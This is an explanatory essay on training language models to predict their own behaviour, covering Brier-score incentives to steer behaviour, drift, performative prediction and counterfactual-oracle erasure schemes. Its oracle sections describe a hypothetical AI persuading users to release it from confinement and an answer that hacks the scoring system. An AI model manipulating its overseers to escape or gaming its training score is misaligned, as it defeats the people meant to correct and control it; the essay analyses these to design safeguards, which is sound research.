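# Training a model to predict its own behavior without changing that behavior

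## How a model can score well at predicting itself by changing what it does

Self-prediction training teaches an AI model, usually a large language model, to predict what it would do if it received a given input. A developer asks the model what it would do and records the answer, called the self-prediction. The developer also gives the model the input directly and records what it does, called the target behavior. Training then adjusts the model so that the two agree more often.

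*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. A prompt asks whether a company should charge its customers for software updates and offers two replies: A, "Let's do it!", and B, "This is unnecessary". The model picks A. In a separate conversation, the model reads the same prompt as a hypothetical and must say whether it would have chosen the more wealth-seeking option. The correct answer is "yes" because this model picks A, and it would be "no" for a model that picks B, whatever the merits of charging for updates.

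Other questions concern the causes of behavior. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) train models to say whether a specific edit to a prompt would change their response. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program containing a function with two parameters named "max" and "min". It misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made the error in 1 of 30. So if asked whether renaming the parameters would change its description, Gemma should say yes.

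In both cases a developer can find the answer by running the model, and Karvonen and colleagues say such predictions have no use in themselves. The hope is that the skill will carry over to situations where running the model is impractical. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, point out that behavioral tests cover only a small fraction of the settings in which a model may be deployed. Long tasks with tools and several parties are expensive to stage and hard to measure faithfully. Li (2024), in *Introspective Interpretability*, considers ordinary users, who could ask a model whether their own suggestion had swayed its medical diagnosis.

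Researchers are interested in training models to predict their own behavior because untrained models do it poorly. Blandfort and Pawar compared how often models said they would do something with how often they did it, across nine behavioral tests and twelve models. When the models were given only a description of the situation, the correlation between the two was just 0.04.

### What the score rewards

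A language model computes its output using a very large set of numbers called its weights. For any input, the weights determine the probability of each possible output, and these probabilities make up the model's policy. The model can therefore answer the same question differently on different runs. For example, it might answer "yes" six times in ten.

Training uses a loss, a number that is higher when the model's output is worse. For each weight, the gradient of the loss gives how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. The training algorithm uses the gradient to move all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works, usually on a smaller and more specialized set of examples. For example, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned models on 30,000 questions about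 the models' own responses.

A common loss for probability predictions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who says 0.6 loses 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning the expected loss is lowest when the stated probability equals the true one. A weather forecaster scored this way does best by reporting honestly, because the forecast has no effect on the rain. But when a model predicts itself, the same weights produce both the prediction and the event.

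Suppose a model answers "yes" to some question with probability p and predicts that it will do so with probability q. It loses (1 − q)² when it answers "yes" and q² when it answers "no", so its expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term (q − p)² is the prediction error, which is zero when q equals p. The term p(1 − p) is the variability of the behavior, and no choice of q affects it. A model that answers "yes" 60% of the time and predicts 0.6 has a loss of 0.24, which no other prediction can lower. If the model changes to answering "yes" 99% of the time and predicts 0.99, its loss falls to about 0.01.

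| Probability of "yes" (p) | Prediction (q) | Prediction error | Variability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |

In the rows with q = 0.60, the score improves as p rises from 0.60 to 1, even though the prediction goes from exactly correct to wrong by 40 percentage points.

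The expected loss expands to q² − 2pq + p, and its derivative with respect to p is 1 − 2q. At q = 0.6 the derivative is −0.2, so a small increase in p lowers the loss. At q = 0.3 it is +0.4, so a small decrease does. The loss therefore pushes behavior toward whichever answer the model already predicts, and pushes harder when the prediction is more confident. Training also moves the prediction toward the behavior, as intended. In the example, p rises first, q follows it, and the higher q strengthens the push on p. If nothing else in training opposes this, the model ends up always saying "yes" and always predicting "yes".

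A model that learns to behave the same way almost every time can get a nearly perfect score, but it may not have learned anything about itself, since a fixed reply of "yes, almost certainly" would earn the same score. Its behavior has also changed for a reason unrelated to quality. If a model abandons a correct answer under pressure from the user 60% of the time and predicts this accurately, the loss still pushes it toward giving in every time. The loss also removes variety that a developer may want in creative work or on questions where the considerations are balanced. The problem can arise even when the behavior isn't random. A model asked to predict the second character of its responses could make the task easy by beginning every response with the same word.

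Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, described the same two options for a content recommender scored on how well it predicts what users will click. The system can get better at predicting, or it can change its users so that they are easier to predict. Krueger et al. call changing the users a form of cheating, because the designers meant the system to solve the task it was given, not to alter it.

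Li views behavior that moves toward its description more favorably, arguing that if training also makes a model's conduct consistent with its explanations, the model will come to rely on mechanisms that people can describe and will act more predictably across contexts. This is a reasonable goal, particularly when the description states a good policy, but it differs from finding out what the model already does. A developer who uses a single score for both goals cannot tell from a rise in that score which one was achieved. The Brier loss also favors predictable behavior regardless of whether that behavior is good.

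### Incentive, drift and influence

Behavior can move during self-prediction training, or because of a prediction, in three ways that call for different remedies.

An incentive exists when the training signal rewards changing the target behavior so that it is easier to predict. This doesn't imply that the model wants anything. In the example, the incentive is the derivative 1 − 2q. It affects training only if the score depends on what the current model does and the algorithm can trace the score back to that behavior. The algorithm can do this by differentiating through p, or by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that led to high reward more likely. If a developer instead samples the model's answers beforehand and stores them in a file, the labels are fixed zeros and ones, and changing the current behavior doesn't improve the score.

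Whether a learner exploits an incentive can depend on seemingly harmless details of the training procedure. Krueger and colleagues built a small test in which a learner predicts two random quantities, both centered on zero, so the right prediction for each is zero. They added a shortcut that let the learner reduce its future loss by predicting above 0.5 for one quantity, which made the other less variable afterwards. Learners trained with ordinary gradient methods did not take the shortcut. Population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and replaces the worst with copies of the best, could produce learners that did.

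Drift is a change in the target behavior that nothing rewards. It happens because prediction and behavior share weights, so an update that improves prediction can also disturb the behavior. Krueger and colleagues note in a footnote that removing an incentive for a behavior does not prohibit it, and it may still occur incidentally.

When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models to predict their own behavior from fixed records of it, that behavior changed in all four. It changed more than six times as much in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B as in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The researchers suggest that shared weights cause this drift. With drift that large, a model can end up accurately describing how it used to behave. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, raise the same worry about training on labels from an earlier copy of a model. Re-elicitation can check for this problem by measuring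 the behavior again after training and comparing the predictions with the new measurements.

Re-elicitation alone cannot show whether a model has learned about itself, because drift can also make behavior easier to predict. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B to predict properties of its single responses, then tested it on DiscrimEval, which measures demographic bias in decisions. Llama's statements about itself matched its behavior better than before. But the average behavior of other models, which uses no information from Llama, had improved as a predictor by about as much. Llama had become more typical, and that accounted for essentially the whole gain. The training labels came from recorded behavior, so training did not reward Llama for becoming typical. Drift does not always have this effect. After a different fine-tune, DeepSeek-V4-Flash became slightly harder to predict from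 the other models' average on the same test.

Influence occurs when the behaving model, or someone acting on it, sees the prediction and this changes what happens. It requires no change in the weights. If a model writes "I would say yes" and then receives the question in the same conversation, the prediction is part of its input. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) put a "Yes" or "No" in a model's own previous turn and measured how far this shifted the odds of its answer to a different question. The odds shifted even though the conversation contained no instruction for the model to agree with itself. This evidence is indirect, because an earlier answer to another question is not a self-prediction, but a prediction left in view seems at least as likely to shift the answer.

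A prediction can also affect a model's behavior through the people who read it. A developer who reads that a model will probably misuse a certain tool may take the tool away, which makes the prediction false. Other predictions come true because people act on them. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) mentions a forecast that a stock will rise, which leads investors to bid up its price.

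When a prediction influences the behavior it predicts, its accuracy has to be judged after that influence. Following Treutlein and Hudson in *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, let f(q) be the probability of an event after the prediction q has had its effect. A prediction is a fixed point if f(q) = q, that is, if it is still true after its effects. If a model always conforms to the prediction it reads, every prediction is a fixed point, so accuracy doesn't show how the model would have behaved without reading one. The expected Brier loss is then q(1 − q), which is lowest when q is 0 or 1, so the score again rewards making the behavior uniform, this time through what the prediction says. A proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee honest reports here either. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that for every strictly proper rule,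 under some forms of influence the best-scoring report is not a fixed point, even when exactly one fixed point exists.

### Four designs

Researchers have four main designs for keeping prediction from changing behavior, and a developer can combine them.

In the first design, the labels come from the behavior of a snapshot, a saved copy of the model that training does not update. The current model therefore cannot improve its score by changing its behavior, though its behavior could still drift.

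A stop-gradient makes the training algorithm treat a quantity as a constant, in this case the measured behavior of the current model. In the Brier example, the algorithm still corrects q but ignores the derivative 1 − 2q. This design is therefore also meant to remove the incentive to change the behavior, but its labels are updated as the model changes.

Developers can instead train only a separate component to make the prediction, such as a second model or a small network attached to the model's internal activity. This leaves the weights that produce the behavior unchanged, which is meant to rule out both drift in the behavior and the incentive to change it to score better.

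The remaining design scores a prediction only if neither the behaving model nor anyone acting on it saw the prediction. The idea comes from Armstrong and O'Rourke's proposal for a question-answering AI that earns reward only when nobody reads its answer. The design is meant to stop predictions from influencing behavior, since an unread prediction cannot score better by changing the outcome.

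## What the mathematics says about frozen targets and blocked gradients

A snapshot and a stop-gradient both remove the incentive by deleting the same term from the gradient. To see this, let π be the model's policy on some input, y a response sampled from π, and q the model's self-prediction. S(q, y) is the score that the prediction earns, with higher scores better. Without any safeguard, training maximizes the average score

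J = E[S(q, y)], with y drawn from π.

The weights affect J by setting q and also by setting π, so the gradient with respect to the weights, written ∇, has two terms:

∇J = E[∇S(q, y)] + E[S(q, y) ∇log π(y)].

The prediction term, E[∇S(q, y)], gives the direction that improves the prediction with the responses held fixed. The behavior term contains ∇log π(y), the direction that makes the response y more likely. Multiplying this by the score makes well-predicted responses more common at the expense of badly predicted ones.

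For a yes/no question and the Brier score, S(q, y) = −(q − y)², the gradient becomes

∇J = 2(p − q)∇q + (2q − 1)∇p,

where p is again the probability of "yes". The factor 2q − 1 is the derivative from the previous section with its sign reversed, because J is a score and not a loss. When p and q are both 0.6, the prediction term is zero, but the behavior term still pushes the model toward "yes".

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) surveys research on predictions that change what they predict. It uses the terms learning and steering for the two ways of getting a good score. In the earlier example, where p and q rose from 0.6 to 0.99, the new prediction would have a loss of 0.39 against the old behavior, compared with 0.24 for the original prediction. The new prediction fits the old behavior worse, so steering accounts for the whole improvement in score.

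Some researchers include the behavior term on purpose. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) derives the same two terms for cases such as a bank whose lending model leads customers to open more credit lines. The goal there is the lowest loss after customers have reacted, so the update includes an estimate of the behavior term. Estimating it takes some effort, because the bank can learn how customers react only by trying different models. In self-prediction training, the software already has the exact probability of every response, so the behavior term is easy to compute and easy to include by accident.

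A stop-gradient on the behavior removes this term because the algorithm treats the sampled y as a constant and differentiates only S(q, y). With a snapshot, y comes from an old policy that the current weights do not affect, so ∇log π(y) is zero and no explicit stop-gradient is needed. In the Brier case, the remaining term is 2(p − q)∇q, where p is the current model's behavior under a stop-gradient and the old model's behavior under a snapshot.

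### Why the behavior can still drift

The prediction term changes the weights in order to change q, and the same weights also determine p. With a stop-gradient and a small step of size η, the behavior changes by about

Δp ≈ 2η(p − q)(∇q · ∇p).

The dot product ∇q · ∇p is large when the weight changes that raise the prediction also raise the probability of "yes". It is zero when the prediction and the probability depend on separate weights, so a separate predictor avoids the problem.

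Unlike the incentive, this drift does not systematically push behavior toward being more predictable. If p and q are both 0.6, the drift is zero on average, whereas the incentive would keep pushing p upward. Individual steps can still change the behavior because each one uses a sampled response y, which is 0 or 1, in place of p. Each step therefore changes the weights even when the prediction is exactly right. These changes average to zero, but they may not cancel in a finite training run.

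### How often to refresh the snapshot

Labels from a snapshot go out of date as the model's behavior drifts, so a developer can refresh the snapshot by replacing it with a copy of the current model and collecting new labels. If this happens at every training step, the snapshot is always identical to the current model, and training on its responses is the same as using a stop-gradient. A stop-gradient and a permanently frozen copy therefore differ only in how often the snapshot is refreshed, and a developer can choose a schedule between the two, such as refreshing after each round of fine-tuning. The behavior term is absent however often the snapshot is refreshed.

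*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues) makes a similar distinction for deployed models, between updating a model's parameters, which leaves the data unchanged, and deploying the new model, which changes the data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a "greedy" strategy that deploys after every update and a "lazy" one that makes many updates between deployments. The lazy strategy can work with fewer deployments but needs more samples. It tends to converge faster when the model strongly affects its data, while the greedy strategy does well when the effect is weak. For self-prediction, a refresh means running the current model again on the training inputs, which takes little compute for one-word answers and a lot for long tasks with tools.

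To see what refreshing does, suppose each round trains the model until its prediction matches the label p, and let f(p) be the probability that the model answers "yes" after that training. The previous section used f for a prediction's effect on whoever reads it, but the arithmetic is the same when shared weights cause the change. For example, take f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p and a model that starts by answering "yes" 20% of the time.

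After the first round, the model predicts 0.2 and answers "yes" with probability f(0.2) = 0.4. The developer refreshes the snapshot and trains on the label 0.4, which moves the probability to f(0.4) = 0.5. The next two rounds give 0.55 and 0.575. The probability approaches the fixed point f(0.6) = 0.6, where another round would change nothing. The prediction is off by 0.2 after the first round, and each further round halves the error.

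Refreshing has made the prediction accurate, but it hasn't preserved the behavior. The model now answers "yes" three times as often as it did at the start. Had the developer stopped after one round, the behavior would have moved only half as far, to 0.4, though the model would still be predicting 0.2. Drift therefore leaves a developer with a choice between an outdated description of a model that has changed less and an accurate description of one that has changed more. (With a different f, later rounds could also bring the behavior back toward where it began.)

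The rounds settle here because the slope of f is 0.5, so an error in the label produces a new error half as large. If the slope is greater than 1, errors grow. Let f(p) = 1.5p − 0.3, limited to the range 0 to 1, which again has a fixed point at 0.6. Starting from 0.5, the behavior goes to 0.45, 0.375, 0.26, 0.09 and then 0. Starting from 0.7, it climbs to 1. The model ends up completely predictable even though nothing rewarded it for that. A developer who finds uniform behavior after training therefore can't conclude that an incentive caused it.

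A slope below −1 makes the rounds overshoot. With f(p) = 1.5 − 1.5p, cut off in the same way, the fixed point is still 0.6, but the behavior goes from 0.5 to 0.75, 0.375, 0.94, 0.09 and 1, and then alternates between 0 and 1. More frequent refreshes prevent this. If the prediction moves only a fifth of the way toward the current behavior before each refresh, it goes from 0.5 to 0.55, 0.575 and 0.5875, toward 0.6. Small steps don't help when the slope is above 1, because the behavior keeps moving away faster than the prediction can follow.

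Treutlein and Hudson prove the general version for yes/no predictions. Full retraining converges to a nearby fixed point if the slope there is between −1 and 1. Small gradient steps converge to it if the slope is below 1 and the scoring rule is suitably curved at that point.

| Snapshot refreshed | Final prediction for f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p | Final behavior | Slope of f needed to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
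| Every step (stop-gradient) | 0.6 | 0.6 | Below 1, with small steps |
| Every round | 0.6 | 0.6 | Between −1 and 1 |
| Never | 0.2 | 0.4 | Any |

### Accurate predictions and best-scoring predictions

None of this guarantees that a fixed point exists. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasting was impossible because publishing a forecast would change the economy. Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that a public prediction can come true despite its effects. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain, the result requires only that the outcome depend continuously on the prediction. For a single probability, this follows because f(q) − q is at least 0 when q = 0 and at most 0 when q = 1. If f is continuous, then f(q) = q for some q from 0 to 1.

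A correct prediction may not exist if the outcome does not depend continuously on the prediction. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) repeats an example in which the outcome is 0 if the prediction is above one half and 1 otherwise. No prediction is correct, and repeated retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. A model that reads its own prediction and always does the opposite would behave this way. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) shows another limit on the 1954 result. Even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data.

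Even when a fixed point exists, a model that maximizes its full score may make a different prediction. A prediction is called performatively stable if no other prediction would score better on the outcomes that the original prediction brings about. It is called performatively optimal if it scores best when each prediction is scored on the outcomes that it brings about itself. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, where only reporting the true probability gives the best expected score, the stable predictions are the fixed points, but the optimal predictions are usually different.

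Suppose a model reads its prediction q before acting, and that f(q) = 0.3 + 0.5q. Substituting this into the expected Brier loss gives

q² − 2q(0.3 + 0.5q) + (0.3 + 0.5q) = 0.3 − 0.1q.

The loss is lowest at q = 1, so a model that maximizes its full score predicts "yes" with certainty and then says "yes" 80% of the time, for a loss of 0.20. The accurate prediction, 0.6, gives a loss of 0.24. The 20-percentage-point error adds less to the loss than the more predictable behavior removes.

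In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues show that such cases are typical. The derivative of the full Brier score is 2(f(q) − q) + (2q − 1)f′(q), where f′ is the slope of f. At a fixed point the first term is zero, but the second is zero only if the prediction is one half or has no local effect on the outcome. They prove that if f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, a best-scoring prediction strictly between 0 and 1 is almost certain to be inaccurate.

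In their simulations of yes/no events, with f a straight line, a slope of 0.5 was enough for the best-scoring prediction to be off by up to 25 percentage points. In 948 random cases with five possible outcomes, the distance between the predicted and true probabilities (the square root of the summed squared differences) averaged 0.10. These are toy models, and nobody knows how strongly a typical self-prediction would influence a language model that read it.

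Changing the scoring rule helps only to a limited extent. For yes/no events, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that keep the error below any chosen limit, provided the slope of f is bounded. But as the limit shrinks, the penalty for a given mistake becomes exponentially larger around some probabilities than around others, and a model trained this way might predict well only where the penalty is large. For three or more outcomes, they prove that no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

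Another possible fix is to subtract the variability p(1 − p) from the Brier loss, leaving only the squared error (q − p)². This removes the push toward extreme behavior, but the model can still reduce the loss by moving its behavior p toward its prediction q. If it predicts a probability of 0.9 for a behavior whose actual probability is 0.6, raising the 0.6 reduces the loss just as much as lowering the 0.9 by the same amount.

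A stop-gradient does not change the scoring rule. With it, the gradient of the Brier score is 2(f(q) − q), so training can settle on a prediction between 0 and 1 only if that prediction is accurate. Oesterheld and colleagues prove the same for any proper scoring rule with enough curvature. They analyze two training procedures that use this objective. In repeated risk minimization, each new prediction is the best one for the outcomes that the last prediction produced, so the sequence is q, f(q), f(f(q)) and so on, as with a snapshot refreshed every round. This sequence converges from any starting point if f always shrinks the distance between two predictions by at least some fixed proportion. In repeated gradient ascent, the prediction takes a small step toward the current outcome, then measures the outcome again, as with a stop-gradient. For more than two outcomes, their proof of convergence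 requires the prediction's influence on the outcome to be small compared with how evenly the scoring rule is curved. Under the Brier score, this again means that a small change in the prediction must cause a smaller change in the outcome.

These results depend on how the algorithm computes its updates. Policy-gradient methods, a common form of reinforcement learning, reinforce any prediction that earns a high score, including one that does so by changing the outcome. Training then again moves toward the optimal prediction instead of the accurate one. (If policy gradients are also applied to the behavior itself, they compute the behavior term directly unless the developer masks it out.) Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a search over training settings can have a similar effect, as population-based training could in the test by Krueger and colleagues. The search selects for procedures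 that make outcomes predictable, even if every run uses a stop-gradient.

### When there are several fixed points

A stop-gradient makes training settle on accurate predictions, but an accurate prediction can help cause a bad outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who see a high probability withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely. In their example, publishing a prediction of 10%, 60% or 90% would make that the actual probability of a run.

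The slopes of f at these three points are 0.4, about 1.2 and 0.64, so the fixed point at 60% is unstable and repeated training moves the prediction away from it. A predictor that starts below 60% ends at 10%, and one that starts above 60% ends at 90%. Whether the bank survives therefore depends on the initial prediction, and the score does not favor survival. Self-prediction has the same problem. If a model tends to conform to what it reads about itself, either "I usually give in when the user objects" or "I usually hold my position" could be accurate.

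Treutlein and Hudson accept that a stop-gradient can lead to harmful fixed points, and say that the safest predictors would predict only what they cannot influence. Scoring only unseen predictions is an attempt to meet that condition. Among predictors that do have influence, they prefer ones trained with a stop-gradient for two reasons. First, accurate reports are a better basis for decisions, and they let a developer restrict the system to situations with a single, safe fixed point. Second, the predictor doesn't select among fixed points to serve a goal of its own. A predictor that maximizes its full score does select among them, and if it has to choose among accurate predictions, it never chooses one that lies between two others, because more extreme predictions score better.

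The first reason seems stronger to me than the second alone, because a choice nobody optimized can still be bad.

In the bank example, every run that starts at 70% ends at 90%. To restrict a system to situations with one safe fixed point, a developer would also have to estimate f by showing the model different predictions and recording what it does.

### Which assumptions fail for large networks

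The general convergence theorem, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present it, covers any model whose deployment changes its data. The theorem requires the loss to be strongly convex in the parameters, which means bowl-shaped with curvature of at least γ. The loss's gradient must also change smoothly with the data, at a rate of at most β. Finally, a change in the parameters must shift the data by at most ε times the size of that change. If εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most that ratio. In the example with f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, the ratio is 0.5 and the distance halves each round. If any one of these three conditions does not hold, retraining may not converge.

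Neural networks violate the convexity condition. Their loss has many local minima, so training may not find the best parameters even when the data is fixed. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) reports that without convexity, one can expect training only to reach a point where the gradient is small, and the model at that point may not be exactly stable.

*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) avoids part of this problem by defining stability by a network's predictions rather than its parameters. This assumes that two networks with the same predictions produce the same data, which is reasonable for influence, where people or models react only to the prediction they read. The assumption fails for drift because two networks can make identical self-predictions and behave differently.

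For the same reason, f may not be a fixed function. The calculation above assumed that the behavior after a round depends only on the label. In practice it also depends on the weights at the start of the round, the order of the examples and the number of steps. A developer can reduce this dependence by starting every round from the original weights, but most of the side effects of training would remain. A large model also learns from thousands of questions at once, so training it to predict its answer to one question may change its answer to another. The slope then becomes a table of effects between questions, and effects that are individually small can together be large enough to prevent convergence.

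The behavior may also change abruptly. Developers often run a model so that it always gives its most likely answer. A tiny change in the weights that raises the probability of "yes" from 0.499 to 0.501 then switches the model's answer from "no" to "yes" every time it is asked. Farina and Perdomo note that similar jumps are common when people base decisions on a cutoff, such as when schools assign help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below some level.

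Farina and Perdomo avoid both the smoothness condition and strong convexity by allowing a mixture of models. They prove that if a suitable learning algorithm produces a series of models, choosing one at random gives a stable result on average, however the models affect their data. This is of limited use for self-prediction, because a mixture can be stable even when every model in it is badly wrong about itself. In the example where the outcome is always on the other side of one half, the models in a stable mixture all predict almost exactly one half, but the outcome is always 0 for some of them and always 1 for the others. The mixture is stable because no single prediction would do better across all of it. The proof doesn't need a convex loss, but it applies only to algorithms that do about as well over time as the best single model in hindsight, and the usual guarantee that gradient descent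 does so requires convexity. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) reduces the number of deployments needed for high accuracy, but that number grows with the number of parameters, and large language models have billions.

Finite samples add noise to every label. If a model answers "yes" 60% of the time, an estimate from ten responses has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, and one from a hundred responses about 5. In the example, the shift from one round to the next falls below 5 points after the third refresh, so a developer with a hundred responses per question could no longer tell whether the behavior was still changing. To control noise, the theorems for sampled data require ever smaller steps over an unlimited number of updates, but a fine-tuning run stops after a fixed number.

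The guarantees cover only the inputs used in training. Treutlein and Hudson caution that even when training sets the right incentives on its examples, the model may pursue a different objective on new ones. Deleting the behavior term ensures that the gradient does not reward the model for becoming easier to predict. Experiments are needed to measure how much the behavior changes anyway and whether the predictions are accurate on unfamiliar inputs.

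## Scoring only the predictions that nobody saw

Snapshots and stop-gradients control what training rewards, but they don't stop people from reading a prediction and acting on it. Armstrong and O'Rourke designed a scheme to address this problem in oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions. They assumed a worst case in which the oracle is extremely intelligent, at least one possible answer would persuade its users to release it from confinement, and release would bring it the highest possible reward.

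### How erasure removes the reward for influence

The users ask the oracle to predict a quantity y that can be measured later, such as a share price in three months, and it answers with q. A random draw then decides whether anyone will read q. Usually someone will, in which case the oracle gets a reward of zero and the users shut it down before reading q. With a small probability ε, the draw instead triggers an erasure, which means that no person ever sees q. An automatic system stores q, waits until y is known, and gives the oracle a reward of S(q, y), where S is a proper scoring rule.

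If I is 1 when an erasure happens and 0 otherwise, the oracle's utility function is

R = I · S(q, y),

and its expected value is

E[R] = ε · E[S(q, y) | erasure].

Episodes without an erasure add nothing to this sum, whatever q is. In episodes with an erasure, q cannot affect y because nobody has read it. The answer therefore affects the expected reward only through its accuracy, and since S is proper, the best answer is the expected value of y when nobody reads the prediction. A message that persuades users to release the oracle earns no reward, because users can read it only in episodes where the reward is zero. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) describes the system as unable to influence the world whenever it has an incentive to do so.

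The argument works only if, once an answer is erased, the probabilities of the outcomes are the same whatever the answer was. *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) states this condition. An employee who reads the log of erased answers would break it. The oracle must also have no effect on the draw that decides whether its answer is erased. The Brier score, with its sign reversed to make a reward, is never above zero, and an answer that isn't erased gets zero, so an oracle rewarded this way would do best by avoiding erasure if it could.

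A developer can use the scheme without a reward-seeking agent. In machine learning, an erasure just means that the developer has selected the current episode for training, as Dai (2019) explains in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. A random draw picks the training episodes after the model has answered. The model learns from labels that its own output doesn't influence. Training continues during deployment, which lets the model adjust as the world changes.

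Dai takes the point about the draw from Paul Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, which contrasts the draw with the usual practice of collecting data, training a model and then deploying it. Data collected that way become less relevant over time and may contain correlations that later fail. If a model can't tell which questions will become training data, the training and deployment questions come from the same distribution. The outcomes still differ, however, because people read the predictions made in deployment but not the ones used for training.

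When there is no erasure, Dai's version skips the update, whereas Armstrong and O'Rourke's version gives a reward of zero. The two should train the same predictor on average, because a reward that is zero for every answer doesn't favor any of them, but the zeros can add noise.

### Four oracles on one problem

Armstrong has also simulated four kinds of oracle on a single problem. The oracle publishes a number x between −5 and 5, observes an outcome y and loses (x − y)². The average outcome depends on what the oracle published:

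- f(x) = 2x + 2 for x up to −1
- f(x) = x + 1 for x from −1 to 1
- f(x) = −x²/2 + 19x/6 − 2/3 for x above 1.

This function has fixed points at −2 and 4. The outcome varies around its average, with a standard deviation of 0 for predictions up to −2.5, 1 for predictions between −2.5 and 1, and the prediction itself above 1. As with the Brier loss, the expected loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the average outcome, plus the variance. A prediction of 4 is correct on average but has an expected loss of 16, all of it from variance. Armstrong also added a tiny region around 2.5 where the loss is zero, to represent an answer that hacks the scoring system or tricks the people running it.

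The "deluded" oracle does not account for its own influence and publishes the average of all past outcomes, much like the repeated retraining in the previous section. In 69.3% of 1,000 runs it converged to 4. In the rest it got stuck at the lower limit, −5, where the average outcome is −8 and the loss is 9. The starting point largely determines which happens, because predictions tend to move away from the unstable fixed point at −2, and 70% of the permitted range lies above that point. In both groups of runs, the loss was lower early on than at the end.

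The "low-bandwidth" oracle can publish only the eleven whole numbers. It tries each number repeatedly, then sticks with the one that had the lowest average loss. In about half the runs it chose −2, which is accurate, and in the other half it chose −3, which is off by 1 but produces an outcome with no variance. Both have an expected loss of 1. The "high-bandwidth" oracle does the same with steps of 0.1, so it can try 2.5. Once it finds this hack, it publishes nothing else.

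For the counterfactual oracle, one turn in ten is an erasure, which replaces the published number with 0. The oracle learns only from those turns, when the outcome averages f(0) = 1, so its prediction soon converges to 1. It gains nothing by predicting 2.5, because the hack works only if the oracle publishes that number.

| Oracle | Final prediction | Average outcome after publication | Expected loss when published |
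|---|---|---|---|
| Deluded | 4 or −5 | 4 or −8 | 16 or 9 |
| Low-bandwidth | −2 or −3 | −2 or −4 | 1 |
| High-bandwidth | 2.5 | (hacked) | 0 |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Publishing the counterfactual oracle's prediction raises the average outcome from 1 to 2, so the prediction is wrong by 1 whenever people see it. This oracle's loss is twice that of the low-bandwidth oracle, which picked its answer partly for the answer's effect on the outcome.

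### Hiding a model's predictions from itself

Armstrong and O'Rourke had share prices and company profits in mind, and neither they nor Dai apply the scheme to a model's predictions about itself. A version for self-prediction could work like this:

1. The developer asks the model what it would do on some input and stores the prediction q out of sight of the model and of everyone else.
2. A random draw decides whether this prediction will count for training.
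3. If it will, the developer runs the model on the input in a fresh context, with no trace of q in the prompt, memory, files or tool results, and records the behavior y.
4. Training updates the prediction using S(q, y).
5. If the prediction won't count, anyone may read and use it, and training ignores the episode.

Existing training methods often meet the third condition without aiming to. Karvonen and colleagues, for example, ask for the prediction in a follow-up turn, after the model has responded, so the prediction cannot affect that response.

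A fresh context stops influence through text, but it doesn't stop drift, which comes from the shared weights. It also doesn't remove the incentive by itself. If training also applies the score to the run that produced y, the behavior term from the previous section still pushes the model toward the answer it predicts, even though nobody has seen the prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle avoids this problem because it only answers questions. For self-prediction, a developer must also use a stop-gradient or a snapshot to keep the score from updating the behavior.

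Hiding the text may not be enough for a model that reasons before it acts. In the fresh context, such a model could work out what it would have predicted and then conform to that. In an essay on what oracles might learn, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein describe this problem more generally. They note that the answers to different questions can be logically connected, so one answer can reveal information about another that was hidden. They also expect users who don't receive an answer to rephrase the question and ask again. The hidden prediction is then scored in a world where people have in effect read it.

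A prediction's influence on the outcome is easier to measure in self-prediction than in a market, because a developer can run the same model on the same input with the prediction shown, hidden or altered, and count the responses. Armstrong suggests comparing what an oracle predicts with and without assuming that its prediction will be erased, but this relies on the oracle's own estimates.

### What the hidden answers cost

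Erasure makes training data scarce. Suppose an organization asks its oracle 500 questions a week and erases 2% of the answers. It gets 10 scored predictions a week, so it needs 100 weeks and 50,000 questions to collect 1,000 of them. If the predicted event happens 1% of the time, it will occur in only about 10 of those 1,000 cases. Erasing more answers would speed up training, but people would get fewer of the answers they asked for.

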